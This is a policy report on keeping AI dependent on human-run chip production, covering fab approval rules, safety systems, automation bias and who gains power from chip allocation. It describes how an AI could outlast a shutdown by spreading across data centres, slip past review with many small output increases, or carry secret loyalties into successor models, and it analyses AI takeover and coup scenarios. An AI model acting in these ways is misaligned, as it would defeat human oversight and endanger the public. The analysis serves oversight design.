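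An AI could also rule by directing people through cameras and earpieces, which Cotra and Lee both think will be possible. Lee thinks, or at least hopes, that people would refuse to live like this. But the arrangement need not feel like conquest. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that, before robots replaced human workers, AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing those workers and running organisations better, and many people might welcome the higher wages.

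#### How long the bargain would last

The same growth would pay for the robots that ended the AI's need for people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects any deal with a self-preserving AI to last only until it is able to take over. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Trade with people benefits the AI less and less as its dependence on them ends. People can rely on the arrangement only while

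*D* + *C* > *H*,

where *D* is the value of the AI's dependence on people, *C* is what a conflict would cost it, and *H* is the share of resources that people need. When *D* reaches zero, only the cost of conflict protects them. Laws might still do so, but someone has to enforce the laws. If people no longer can, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself, and people are back to needing AI with good values.

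A ruler with a long-term stake in what people produce has some reason to treat them well. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI that is much stronger than people and has no concern for them might not bring catastrophe. It first considers an AI that people can punish, then one that they cannot punish but that competes with rivals for human output, then one without rivals, and finally one with neither rivals nor a long-term stake in humanity, which it calls the bleakest case. A self-sufficient AI would bring people closer to that last case, since it could produce everything itself and may have no use for what people make.

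### Dangers that dependence does not reduce

People can misuse AI even if it depends on human-run factories. A group that uses AI to help release a pathogen may not care whether any chip factory is running a year later. People who want power may care a great deal, but they can keep the factories running while AI helps them control everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that whoever controlled AI of human-level generality could take control of humanity, and that if several people had access, any one of them might try. Such an AI could be completely obedient, and its need for human workers would not restrain the person giving it orders.

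AI's dependence on people can also fade without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which people stay rich in absolute terms but their share of income from work falls towards zero. AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and production serves people's wishes less and less. Each company automates jobs to cut its own costs, so this can happen without any AI breaking a law or planning a takeover.

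Governments may then be less attentive to citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares them to the governments of states such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, which rely on oil revenue instead of their citizens' work. Its claim that most people in such states are very poor is wrong about Saudi Arabia. The comparison is more convincing about political influence, since a government can ignore its citizens more easily if it does not need their taxes. AI might still depend on a few million technicians, but their bargaining power would not necessarily help anyone else.

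### When dependence gives people real protection

People can use their leverage over a dangerous AI only if they know that it relies on them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The need to establish who was behind the attack emerged as a key issue for the international response. An AI that bought its supplies through ordinary companies would be even harder to identify. Cotra suggests that one warning sign would be an AI taking steps towards supplying itself, which it would have to do if it were attempting a takeover soon.

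People must also be able to act together, and this is easier with chips than with electricity. An AI that wants new chips needs every essential supplier to cooperate. If ten suppliers each had an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would keep working for it would be only 11%. Electricity is harder to withhold, because power plants are everywhere and the AI needs only a few. A boycott by most countries would fail if one country kept its data centres running.

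People must also choose the right AI systems to refuse. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI populations that rely on people to restore them, and finds that this reliance can favour AI that benefits people, but only if people keep supporting such AI. If they repair and copy whichever systems earn the most money, dependence rewards profitable behaviour, whether or not it is safe.

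The refusal must also take effect in time. Cutting a data centre's power stops it within minutes or hours, once its backup supply runs out, but stopping chip factories would take years to work. If the world's stock of AI chips lost a fifth of its capacity each year, an AI would still have about half of it three years after the last delivery. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that there is "no single plug to pull," and an AI that had spread widely could survive the loss of any one data centre.

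Finally, people must be able to live through the stoppage. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic responses, including shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with strong electromagnetic pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. These could do enormous damage to the power grid, yet buildings might shield the AI's computers. Vermeer concludes that none of the three responses is likely to be reliable, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis.

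Less extreme measures could also do too much harm for people to use them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical ability to switch off an AI but have no other way to do the AI's work. If hospitals, banks and food distributors depend on the same data centres as a hostile AI, people may hesitate until it is too late. Backup systems and workers who still know how to do the job without AI would make a shutdown easier to bear. People could manage for years without new AI chips, but refusing to make them would work slowly. To protect themselves quickly, people need to be able to cut power to data centres without losing the services that keep them alive.

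## How could people or non-AI systems be kept in charge of production?

Governments could require human approval for new fabs, reserve some steps of chipmaking for human workers, and keep general-purpose AI out of factory controls. Such rules would work better for large, slow decisions, such as building a fab, than for the many small decisions involved in running one, because people tend to accept advice from a machine that is usually right.

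Requiring a certain number of human workers would not be enough to keep people in charge, because an AI could direct those workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could manage the people who build the first capable general-purpose robots.

### How developed the idea is

No government or research group appears to have published a detailed rule on who or what may run AI chip factories, but there are more general proposals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in specific fields and restrict its ownership of assets. Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee that robots much smarter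 than people could build robot factories, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He wants AI companies to show independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms.

Official positions are no more specific about factories. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes an international agreement with four principles, including that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself, and the statement does not mention chipmaking. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current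 safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. These doubts are a reason to want safeguards that do not depend on an AI's good behaviour, and human control of the factories could be one.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial plants. It was written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The advice is voluntary and aims to prevent accidents and cyberattacks in critical infrastructure. Applying it, or any of the general proposals, to keep chip production under human control is this report's inference, as are the details of the rules below.

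### Rules that governments could adopt

#### Approval for new fabs and production orders

A government could require a named official to approve every new fab, every large order for chipmaking machines and every increase in output beyond a licensed amount. New fabs are the easiest to control, because they take years to build and need machines from very few suppliers. Inspectors would monitor building sites, machine deliveries and the number of wafers entering production. The host country could enforce the rule by withholding permits or electricity, and countries that export chipmaking machines could refuse to supply unapproved fabs.

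Production orders are harder to oversee, because inspectors would also have to monitor the people who approve them. An official who has never refused a request may have received only good ones, or may have stopped reading them. Regulators could record how long officials spend on each request and include a few bad requests to see who notices. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

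#### People at critical steps

A law could also reserve certain steps for trained people, such as approving a new recipe for a lithography machine or replacing its worn parts. American nuclear power rules similarly set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. National safety inspectors could enforce the law by checking staff rosters, maintenance records and the logs of who gave each command, and by making surprise visits to see whether the machine stops when its operator leaves. Equipment makers, whose engineers already service the machines, could help them.

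Such a rule would do more to keep people making decisions than to keep AI dependent on them. Once robots can do a reserved step, the law is the only reason a person still does it, and an AI that had seized a fab could ignore the law. To keep AI dependent on people, companies would have to avoid training AI in the skill or installing robots that could use it. That would be hard to enforce, since the same robots might be useful for other jobs in the building.

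#### Limits on robots that build robots or chips

To prevent robots from multiplying as fast as Binder describes, a government could limit how much work they do in robot factories or fabs. A complete ban would force existing plants to close, because robot arms already help build other robot arms.

A limit would need a measure of how close robots are to sustaining their own numbers. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) provides the start of one by including an effective reproduction number for robots in its model. While this number is below 1, the robot population depends on factories that people organise. When robots' own production exceeds their losses, the population can sustain itself, and then either levels off or keeps growing.

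Suppose a million robots last five years each, and factories make 400,000 new ones a year. If robots contribute 30% of the work, they account for 120,000 new robots a year, or 600,000 over their working lives, so the reproduction number is 0.6. If they contribute 60%, it rises to 1.2. In the model, robots could become self-sustaining while people still far outnumber them, so a limit on the number of robots alone could fail to prevent this.

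This measure wrongly treats the work of people and robots as interchangeable. If people still do one step that no robot can, production stops without them, even when the calculated number is above 1. Regulators would need to know which steps still require people, as well as how the total work is divided between people and robots. They would have to inspect robot factories and could track precision reducers, the scarce gears in robot joints. The governments of the main robot-making countries, especially China, would have to enforce the limit.

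The robotics industry is unlikely to do this by itself. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) notes that Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other companies have called for rules on arming general-purpose robots, but considers this effort very narrow. Voluntary limits might also provide no firm legal basis for holding violators to account. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario without a law, in which private companies own enough robots by 2029 to sustain their own mining and manufacturing while legislatures are still arguing. A limit would be easier to pass before companies had built such fleets than after.

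#### Bans on general-purpose AI in factory control

A narrower rule would let AI advise people but bar general-purpose systems, such as large language models, from sending commands to machines. CISA and its partners come close to recommending this. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Under the rule, plants could still use smaller predictive models, such as those that look for signs of a failing pump.

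Inspectors would have to check what software each controller runs and which networks can reach it. This is difficult because some suppliers now build AI into industrial equipment. CISA recommends that buyers ask suppliers for a list of AI components, the location of any outside servers that run them, and a way to turn AI features off. Safety regulators could make these requests compulsory, and equipment makers could refuse to service machines with unapproved software.

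The ban would also have to cover programs that AI writes for conventional controllers. A controller might contain no AI but follow instructions that an AI wrote and nobody understood. People would need to review and test those instructions before using them, which is practical for a short program but much less so for the software of an entire fab.

### What a non-AI system means in a factory

Many factory controllers follow fixed rules that engineers write in advance, such as "if the temperature exceeds 150°C, close the valve". They apply the same rules every time and do not learn from data or work out new ways to reach a goal. Engineers can test a simple rule in nearly every situation that might arise, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

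A law would need to define AI carefully. CISA's guidance describes conventional control routines as AI systems that do not use machine learning, so a ban that used this definition could prohibit the controllers it was meant to allow. A better definition would cover only systems that learn their behaviour from data. This would still include some modern controllers, which use small trained models to detect faults, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to exempt them.

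Plants that handle dangerous materials often have two control systems. The main controller runs the process. A separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, acts only when something goes wrong. If a chemical reactor overheats, for example, the safety system shuts off the supply of chemicals and opens vents to lower the pressure, whatever the main controller is doing.

IEC 61511 is the international standard for such safety systems in the process industries, which include chemical plants and refineries. It does not cover chip production as a whole, though fabs also use toxic and flammable gases. According to Control Global, a trade magazine, the ordinary control system is not allowed to perform the safety functions that the standard rates for reliability. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) explains that separating the two systems stops one fault from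 disabling both. Separation also lets engineers change the ordinary control system, which they do often, without altering the safety system.

In the strictest designs, the two systems are not connected and often come from different suppliers. In others, they share a network, an engineer's computer or even a processor. The 61508 Association, an industry group, warns that cybersecurity risks increase as the systems become more integrated. It also describes complete separation as a legacy concept and says integrated designs are increasingly common. This means many plants have moved away from the arrangement that would best resist a hostile AI.

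### What IEC 61511 guarantees against an adversary

The standard rates safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. At level 1, a function may fail at most one time in ten, and at level 3, at most one time in 1,000. If a main controller let a reactor overheat once in ten years, and a level 3 function failed one time in 1,000, the two failures should coincide about once in 10,000 years. But this calculation assumes the failures are independent, and an attacker who controls both systems can make them fail together.

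*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces clauses from IEC 61511 that require a security risk assessment, resilience against the risks identified, and access controls on the computers that engineers use to change the safety system. But a plant can meet the standard without defending against a hostile AI far more capable than any person if its assessment does not consider such an attacker.

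According to the same chapter, these requirements would not eliminate weaknesses that investigators have found in nuclear plants. Staff had charged phones from control-room computers and had not changed the factory passwords on equipment. A contractor had accidentally loaded malicious software during remote maintenance. Complete separation does not guarantee security either. The Stuxnet malware reached a closely guarded Iranian nuclear site in 2010, probably on a USB stick.

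Later editions of the standard may deal with AI more directly, but none has come out yet. A pack of the standard that IEC (2026) published in February still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. IEC says the draft third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, clarifies how it applies to AI. The British standards body BSI notes that the draft's scope still leaves most requirements for dealing with malicious action to separate security standards.

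An attack in 2017 showed how an independent safety system can fail. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how a group linked to a Russian government institute broke into the office and control networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, and from there gained complete remote control of its safety system. The plant shut down safely only because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and a more careful attacker might have left no such bugs.

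The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, sending data out through one-way links, and locking controllers in cabinets. Operators should also audit the physical keys that permit changes to a controller's program. These measures make remote attacks much harder, but an AI could still deceive or bribe someone with a key. The safest devices have no program to change. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high and cannot receive a malicious command, though someone could still tamper with it by hand.

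### When an AI asks to double a fab's output

Suppose a fab has a licence to process 20,000 wafers a month, and its AI scheduler recommends processing 40,000. The scheduler runs on the company's office network, where it receives copies of factory data through a one-way link and cannot send commands to any machine. CISA recommends a similar arrangement.

The recommendation goes to the fab's production manager and then to a government official. It contains a demand forecast, a list of machines to buy and a safety analysis, all written by the same AI scheduler. A close reading would show whether these agree with one another, but not whether they are accurate. To check that, someone would have to call customers, compare the machine list with suppliers' records and ask engineers to redo the safety analysis without the scheduler, which might take weeks. If the scheduler's last fifty recommendations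 turned out well, the manager and the official may be tempted to skip these checks and sign in an afternoon.

The increase could also avoid review entirely. If the official only reviews increases above 5%, eighteen increases of 4% would slightly more than double output without triggering one. The AI may learn to ask for small increases without intending to deceive anyone, if its developers reward it for raising output and reviews cause delays. The threshold should therefore apply to the total increase since the last full review.

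If the manager goes ahead despite the official's refusal, a conventional controller at the start of the production line still counts the wafers and admits no more than about 670 a day. Raising this limit takes two physical keys, one held by the company and the other by the government, so the manager cannot carry out the plan. But like any cap on wafers, this one would not stop the company from switching from phone processors to AI processors. To prevent that, inspectors would need to check the masks, the patterned plates that determine which circuit a lithography machine prints.

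If extra production pushes the pressure in a gas pipe too high, the independent safety system closes the valve, even if the main controller signals it to stay open. But if the pressure, temperature and gas flow all stay within their limits, the safety system does nothing, however many chips the fab makes. Engineers could build a separate stop that halts the line when the wafer count exceeds the licensed limit. IEC 61511 covers dangerous processes and does not require this. Managers would probably resist it because a sudden stop can ruin expensive wafers, and an attacker could trigger one deliberately.

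### Why approval tends to become a formality

Most factory decisions are much smaller than doubling output. If a scheduler made 1,000 recommendations a day and each took ten minutes to check, the company would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If each took 30 seconds, one person could check almost all of them in one shift. A rule that only required a human signature would allow either arrangement, and a company trying to save money would prefer the single reviewer.

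People also defer to automated advice when they have time to think. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A fab manager does different work and perhaps has more time, so these figures may not carry over, but they suggest that expertise reduces the tendency to defer without removing it.

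CISA and its partners warn of the same problem in industrial plants, though they base this on judgement, not experiments. Operators who rely on AI may miss a danger that the AI has missed, and they may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Frequent false alarms can also distract them. The agencies recommend training people to check AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. They also want plants to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation. Regularly operating without AI would help show whether the staff could still cope.

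### Competition between companies and countries

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to those that give AI more control, perhaps until strict oversight makes it impossible to compete. Employers may also stop training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, so there might be few human experts left by the time a law required them. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could oversee AI work that is too fast, large and complex for them to follow.

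They expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary measures. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt limits may fall behind those that don't. They also suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. In chipmaking, regulators could similarly track AI's role in buying machines and changing production recipes.

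The chip industry may withstand this pressure better than most. Because TSMC dominates it, a rule in Taiwan would cover most advanced production at once, and TSMC would not immediately lose customers to a rival with fewer human checks. Customers and governments would still apply pressure because they badly want more chips. If China let AI run its fabs while Taiwan did not, TSMC's advantage might also shrink over time.

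The theory of gradual disempowerment also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Limiting the number of chips might interrupt or at least slow that progress, which would give rules on human oversight more time to work before competition weakened them.

### What human control would cost

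How much output is lost by keeping people in charge depends on which decisions they must make. A two-month review of a new fab would add only 4 to 8% to a construction time of two to four years. Requiring a person to approve every adjustment to every machine would reduce output far more, and it would probably make production worse, because some adjustments have to happen faster than anyone can react. Conventional controllers should keep handling those fast adjustments.

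Workers could be less safe if a law kept them beside toxic gases or heavy machinery when robots could replace them. This would be a greater concern in mines than in fabs, since mining is more dangerous. Lawmakers could reduce this harm by requiring human decisions but letting people make them remotely, though remote control needs network connections that an attacker could use. Nobody appears to have measured the lost output or injuries that such rules would cause in chipmaking.

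Supporters of human control can argue that narrow automation provides most of the benefit of automation. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee estimated that cheaper specialised robots can do 90% of most tasks. If so, a ban on general-purpose robots in fabs would sacrifice little of that benefit today.

The cost would rise as AI improved. If automation covers a share *p* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

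1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

| Speed of automation compared with people | Overall speed with 90% of the work automated | Overall speed with all of it automated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 20 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a rule reserved 10% of the work for people and AI worked five times as fast as they do, production would run at about 70% of the speed of full automation. If AI worked a hundred times as fast, production would run at only 9% of the fully automated speed. A company could hire more people for the reserved work, but only as fast as it could train them. The pressure to abolish the rule would therefore be greatest once AI was capable enough for the rule to be important. A cap on chip output would relieve some of that pressure, because a fab that is not allowed to produce more chips gains little from working faster.

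## Who gains power when the supply of AI chips is controlled?

Production control could make it easier for a small group to seize power with AI, because whoever allocates scarce chips can favour allies and shut out rivals. Supporters hope it will make such a seizure harder. Leaving allocation to the market is also risky, since a few companies already own most AI compute. Rules could spread chips more widely, but governments would have less reason to keep those rules than ones that increase their own power.

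### From allocating chips to seizing power

A cap on production creates a shortage of chips. If chips go to the highest bidders, the richest developers get most of them. If officials allocate the chips, they can reward a company that cooperates with the government or refuse one whose owner funds the opposition, and claim in both cases that they acted for safety. Outsiders would find that claim hard to check, because much of the evidence about a developer's safety is secret.

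Officials who control the supply of AI chips could decide which developer leads without banning any of the others. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long for a developer with a tenth of the compute. If officials limited every other developer to a tenth of their favourite's supply, an explosion that took the favourite one year would take the others about six, which could give the favourite a lead of about five years.

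Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a lead like this could end in a coup if AI surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. By 2030, a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of such AI. A few executives or officials could demand sole access to the best version, perhaps on security grounds, and use it to find weaknesses in the constitution or take over the army's robots.

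They would then need the cooperation of fewer people. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them, so strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little. The head of an AI company could also order its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached military systems. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

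This would take many steps, and armed forces would have to trust AI with their weapons. Chip allocation matters mostly at the start, when one project pulls ahead. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if there is only one leading project, and advises governments not to centralise AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Supporters of production control would say that this exception applies.

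An agreement between the United States and China would not remove the danger. Each government would check that the other stayed within its limit, but would have little reason to object if the other gave its whole allowance to one loyal company.

### The market already concentrates compute

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Google and Meta owned about a third, and a rough guess is that their AI laboratories used half of that. These five developers therefore had perhaps 35 to 45% of the total.

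The AI Futures Project expects power to become far more concentrated if the AI race continues. Even if companies managed to control their AI, one person or a tiny group might command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Voters can't remove the head of a company, so leaving chips to the market would not necessarily give the public more say than letting officials allocate them.

Governments have power over AI companies even without a cap on chips. Scott Alexander points out in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026. According to CNAS, the chip shortage has already given the United States more leverage over who gets chips.

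These are good reasons not to compare production control with an imaginary market in which anyone can buy all the chips they want, but they do not show that officials would distribute chips more widely than the existing market does.

### How Plan A would share access

Plan A is meant to spread power while slowing AI down. Countries that joined would receive a share of the world's compute, companies would publish their research, and all developers would work under a common ceiling. A company with the leader's methods and as much compute could build a comparable system. Alexander, who worked on Plan A, reports its forecast that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

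This depends on the ceiling. If the AI Futures Project's estimate reflects a power law, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would need about three times as long for an intelligence explosion. Companies that far behind would lose an open race, but a ceiling would make the leader wait while they caught up.

Publishing research would also make secret loyalties harder to insert, because outsiders could see how developers trained their systems. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, makes this argument but says the policy would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments to settle for a more limited policy based on outside auditors.

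Sharing AI widely has its own dangers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* warns that as strong hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos model spread, a smaller group can disrupt important digital systems at a moment that suits a coup. If ten companies had capable AI, it would be harder for any one of them to dominate, but insiders at all ten would have the means to try. Defenders would also have similar tools, which they would lack if a single project had a monopoly.

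### Would governments keep the parts that share power?

Alexander is less confident than Plan A that this would work. A less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, and leave out the duty to publish research. It could also cut its citizens off from foreign AI. In Alexander's experience, when the United States tells foreign companies to block American users, they comply. People could get around the block with software that hides their location, but mainly those with technical skills would.

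*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds the same weakness in Plan A's privacy rules. The plan has an elaborate system of threats to stop either government from abandoning the limits on compute, but nothing similar to make them respect users' privacy. One commenter argues that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they will prefer that version. One of Plan A's authors replied that rival plans have the same problem, and that a group of governments would still be much better than a single dictator.

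The commenter's argument is strong where only the United States and China have a say. But the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control parts of the chip supply chain, and could refuse to cooperate unless they received the promised shares. Promises to protect the privacy of American or Chinese users look more fragile, because nobody with comparable leverage has an obvious interest in protecting it.

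Who gains power also depends on the kind of control. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, contrasts a switch that stops everyone's compute with one that lets its holders cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). Plan A's threat to destroy compute is closer to the first kind, because a government that used it would expect to lose its own chips. Licensing is easier to abuse, because an official who refuses a company a licence loses nothing.

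### Countries without a chip industry

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 showed how one government might allocate chips to the rest of the world. It capped exports of compute to most countries (CNAS, 2025). The capped countries included Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose AI plans depended on getting more compute, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

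Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that, beyond security, the rule was meant to keep the training of leading models in the United States and trusted countries, and to make other countries dependent on American technology before China could offer an alternative. The rule required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. To get permission for large projects in capped countries, they also had to plan how to limit Chinese equipment. The United States never enforced the rule, but its design supports the fear that a government will use chip allocation to favour its own industry.

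Some proposals openly favour allies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition of democracies would be larger than a single government, but most of the world's people would still have no say in it.

Even without a cap, poorer countries will probably have little compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. About 70% of the world's people live in those countries.

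A strict cap would make this harder to change, because existing chips would stay with their present owners. If a treaty let the world's stock grow by 20% a year and gave every new chip to countries that had none, those countries would have 17% of the stock after one year and 31% after two, ignoring chips that wear out. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year under the same rule, they would have 60% after one year. Governments that wanted both a tight cap and a fair distribution would therefore have to move existing chips or let other countries use them remotely.

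Using chips remotely costs less than building data centres, but the owner of the chips can cut off access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers can keep some choice by working together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that such countries develop AI jointly, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A joint project would also have more bargaining power over its share of chips than each country would alone.

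### The end of new open-weight models

Open-weight models offer another way to get capable AI without many chips. A country or a medium-sized company can run them on its own servers, where no foreign supplier can read the conversations or withdraw access. Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, though nobody would search for copies of old ones.

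Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom but doubts that open-weight models would survive anyway. Training the best ones now costs over $100 million. If the price reaches $10 billion by 2030, few companies may want to give the result away. Governments may also ban open-weight models sooner because of hacking or terrorism. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so they can't add safeguards later.

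In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the plan's authors said Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban. When another commenter predicted that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. That is a large risk to accept. The exchange also shows that the case for the ban rests more on preventing misuse than on verifying limits on chips.

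Companies' positions on open weights partly follow their interests. In July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the signatories sold access to a closed leading model. Nvidia gains when more organisations run their own models because those organisations need chips.

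OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed days later, after their absence drew attention. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open models, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it wants would remove what makes them useful. A government that limited both chips and open models would leave smaller companies dependent on a few sellers of AI, some of which would have helped write the rules.

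### Developers that make their own chips

Google already designs its own AI chips, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing some with Broadcom. This makes developers less dependent on Nvidia, but they still depend on TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a cap on production at those companies would still apply to chips that developers design themselves.

A developer with its own fab would be harder to supervise. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, told Tesla's shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would probably have to build a gigantic chip factory, which he called a "Terafab". If one owner made chips and trained AI on them, there might be no sale for officials to record. Inspectors would have to count wafers inside the plant and follow the finished chips to the owner's data centres. Officials would still have some leverage, because the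 plant would need lithography machines from ASML and probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from existing suppliers.

Officials who license fabs could also favour particular companies. If they approved one developer's fab and rejected its rivals' fabs, that developer could expand while the rivals waited for TSMC to make their chips. Rejecting all new fabs would protect TSMC from competition. Requiring every fab to sell part of its output to other companies on equal terms would reduce the advantage of owning one.

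### Would chip controls require mass surveillance?

Alexander wrote partly to answer people who called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. He compares them with American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors can see. These rules annoy doctors and patients and contribute to occasional severe shortages, but few people would call them dystopian. Alexander thinks chip rules would be easier to enforce because there are fewer AI chip factories than drug factories. He guesses they would raise chip prices by a few percent and make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated industries in America.

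Adderall is a closer parallel to AI chip controls than Xanax, because the US government limits how much of its active ingredient manufacturers may make each year. Patients have struggled to get it since 2022. Manufacturers did not use their full allowance that year, so the limit was not the only cause. The comparison supports Alexander on surveillance but also suggests production limits can hurt legitimate buyers.

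#### Phones, laptops and home servers

Plan A's rules cover AI chips, not phones or laptops. Alexander cites its estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Even the Chinese government could hardly organise that in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model's, and it used AI chips.

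A secret project could more easily gather enough devices if consumer hardware output doubled. If that seemed likely, Plan A suggests that governments could cap total output and let manufacturers trade permits, have consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI, or do both. At current growth rates, output would not double until the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring this forward. Laptops might cost more under these measures, but nobody would need a licence for one.

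Better algorithms could create the same problem sooner. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years matching today's frontier model would take a ninth of the compute, or about 0.6 to 1.1% of today's phones and computers. The links between devices would still be slow, so this remains a distant danger, but a rule triggered only when hardware output doubles could miss it.

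Readers of Astral Codex Ten worried less about licences than about the redesigned chips. One runs old server hardware at home and fears a fixed limit that ordinary computers will eventually exceed. Others asked how a chip could block AI calculations when graphics use much of the same mathematics. Defenders answered that AI chips are already specialised enough for inspectors to recognise. That is true today, particularly because of HBM, but Nvidia's chips for China show how quickly designers adapt to a threshold. Each change to the rules to catch these new designs could bring more ordinary hardware under control.

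#### What happens inside data centres

The surveillance objection is much stronger when it concerns what people do with AI. According to *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Plan A's verification system would put taps on data-centre cables, giving governments physical access to readable text. If most business, politics and private life comes to depend on AI, that access would cover nearly everything. The medicine comparison does not answer this objection, because a record of who bought a pill reveals far less than a record of everything someone asked an AI.

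Plan A proposes "zero data retention", under which companies would not store consumers' conversations. But according to the critique, full protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while another 100 million would have partial protection and up to 100 billion would have none. If all three allowances were used in full, only about one-millionth of the compute would be fully protected.

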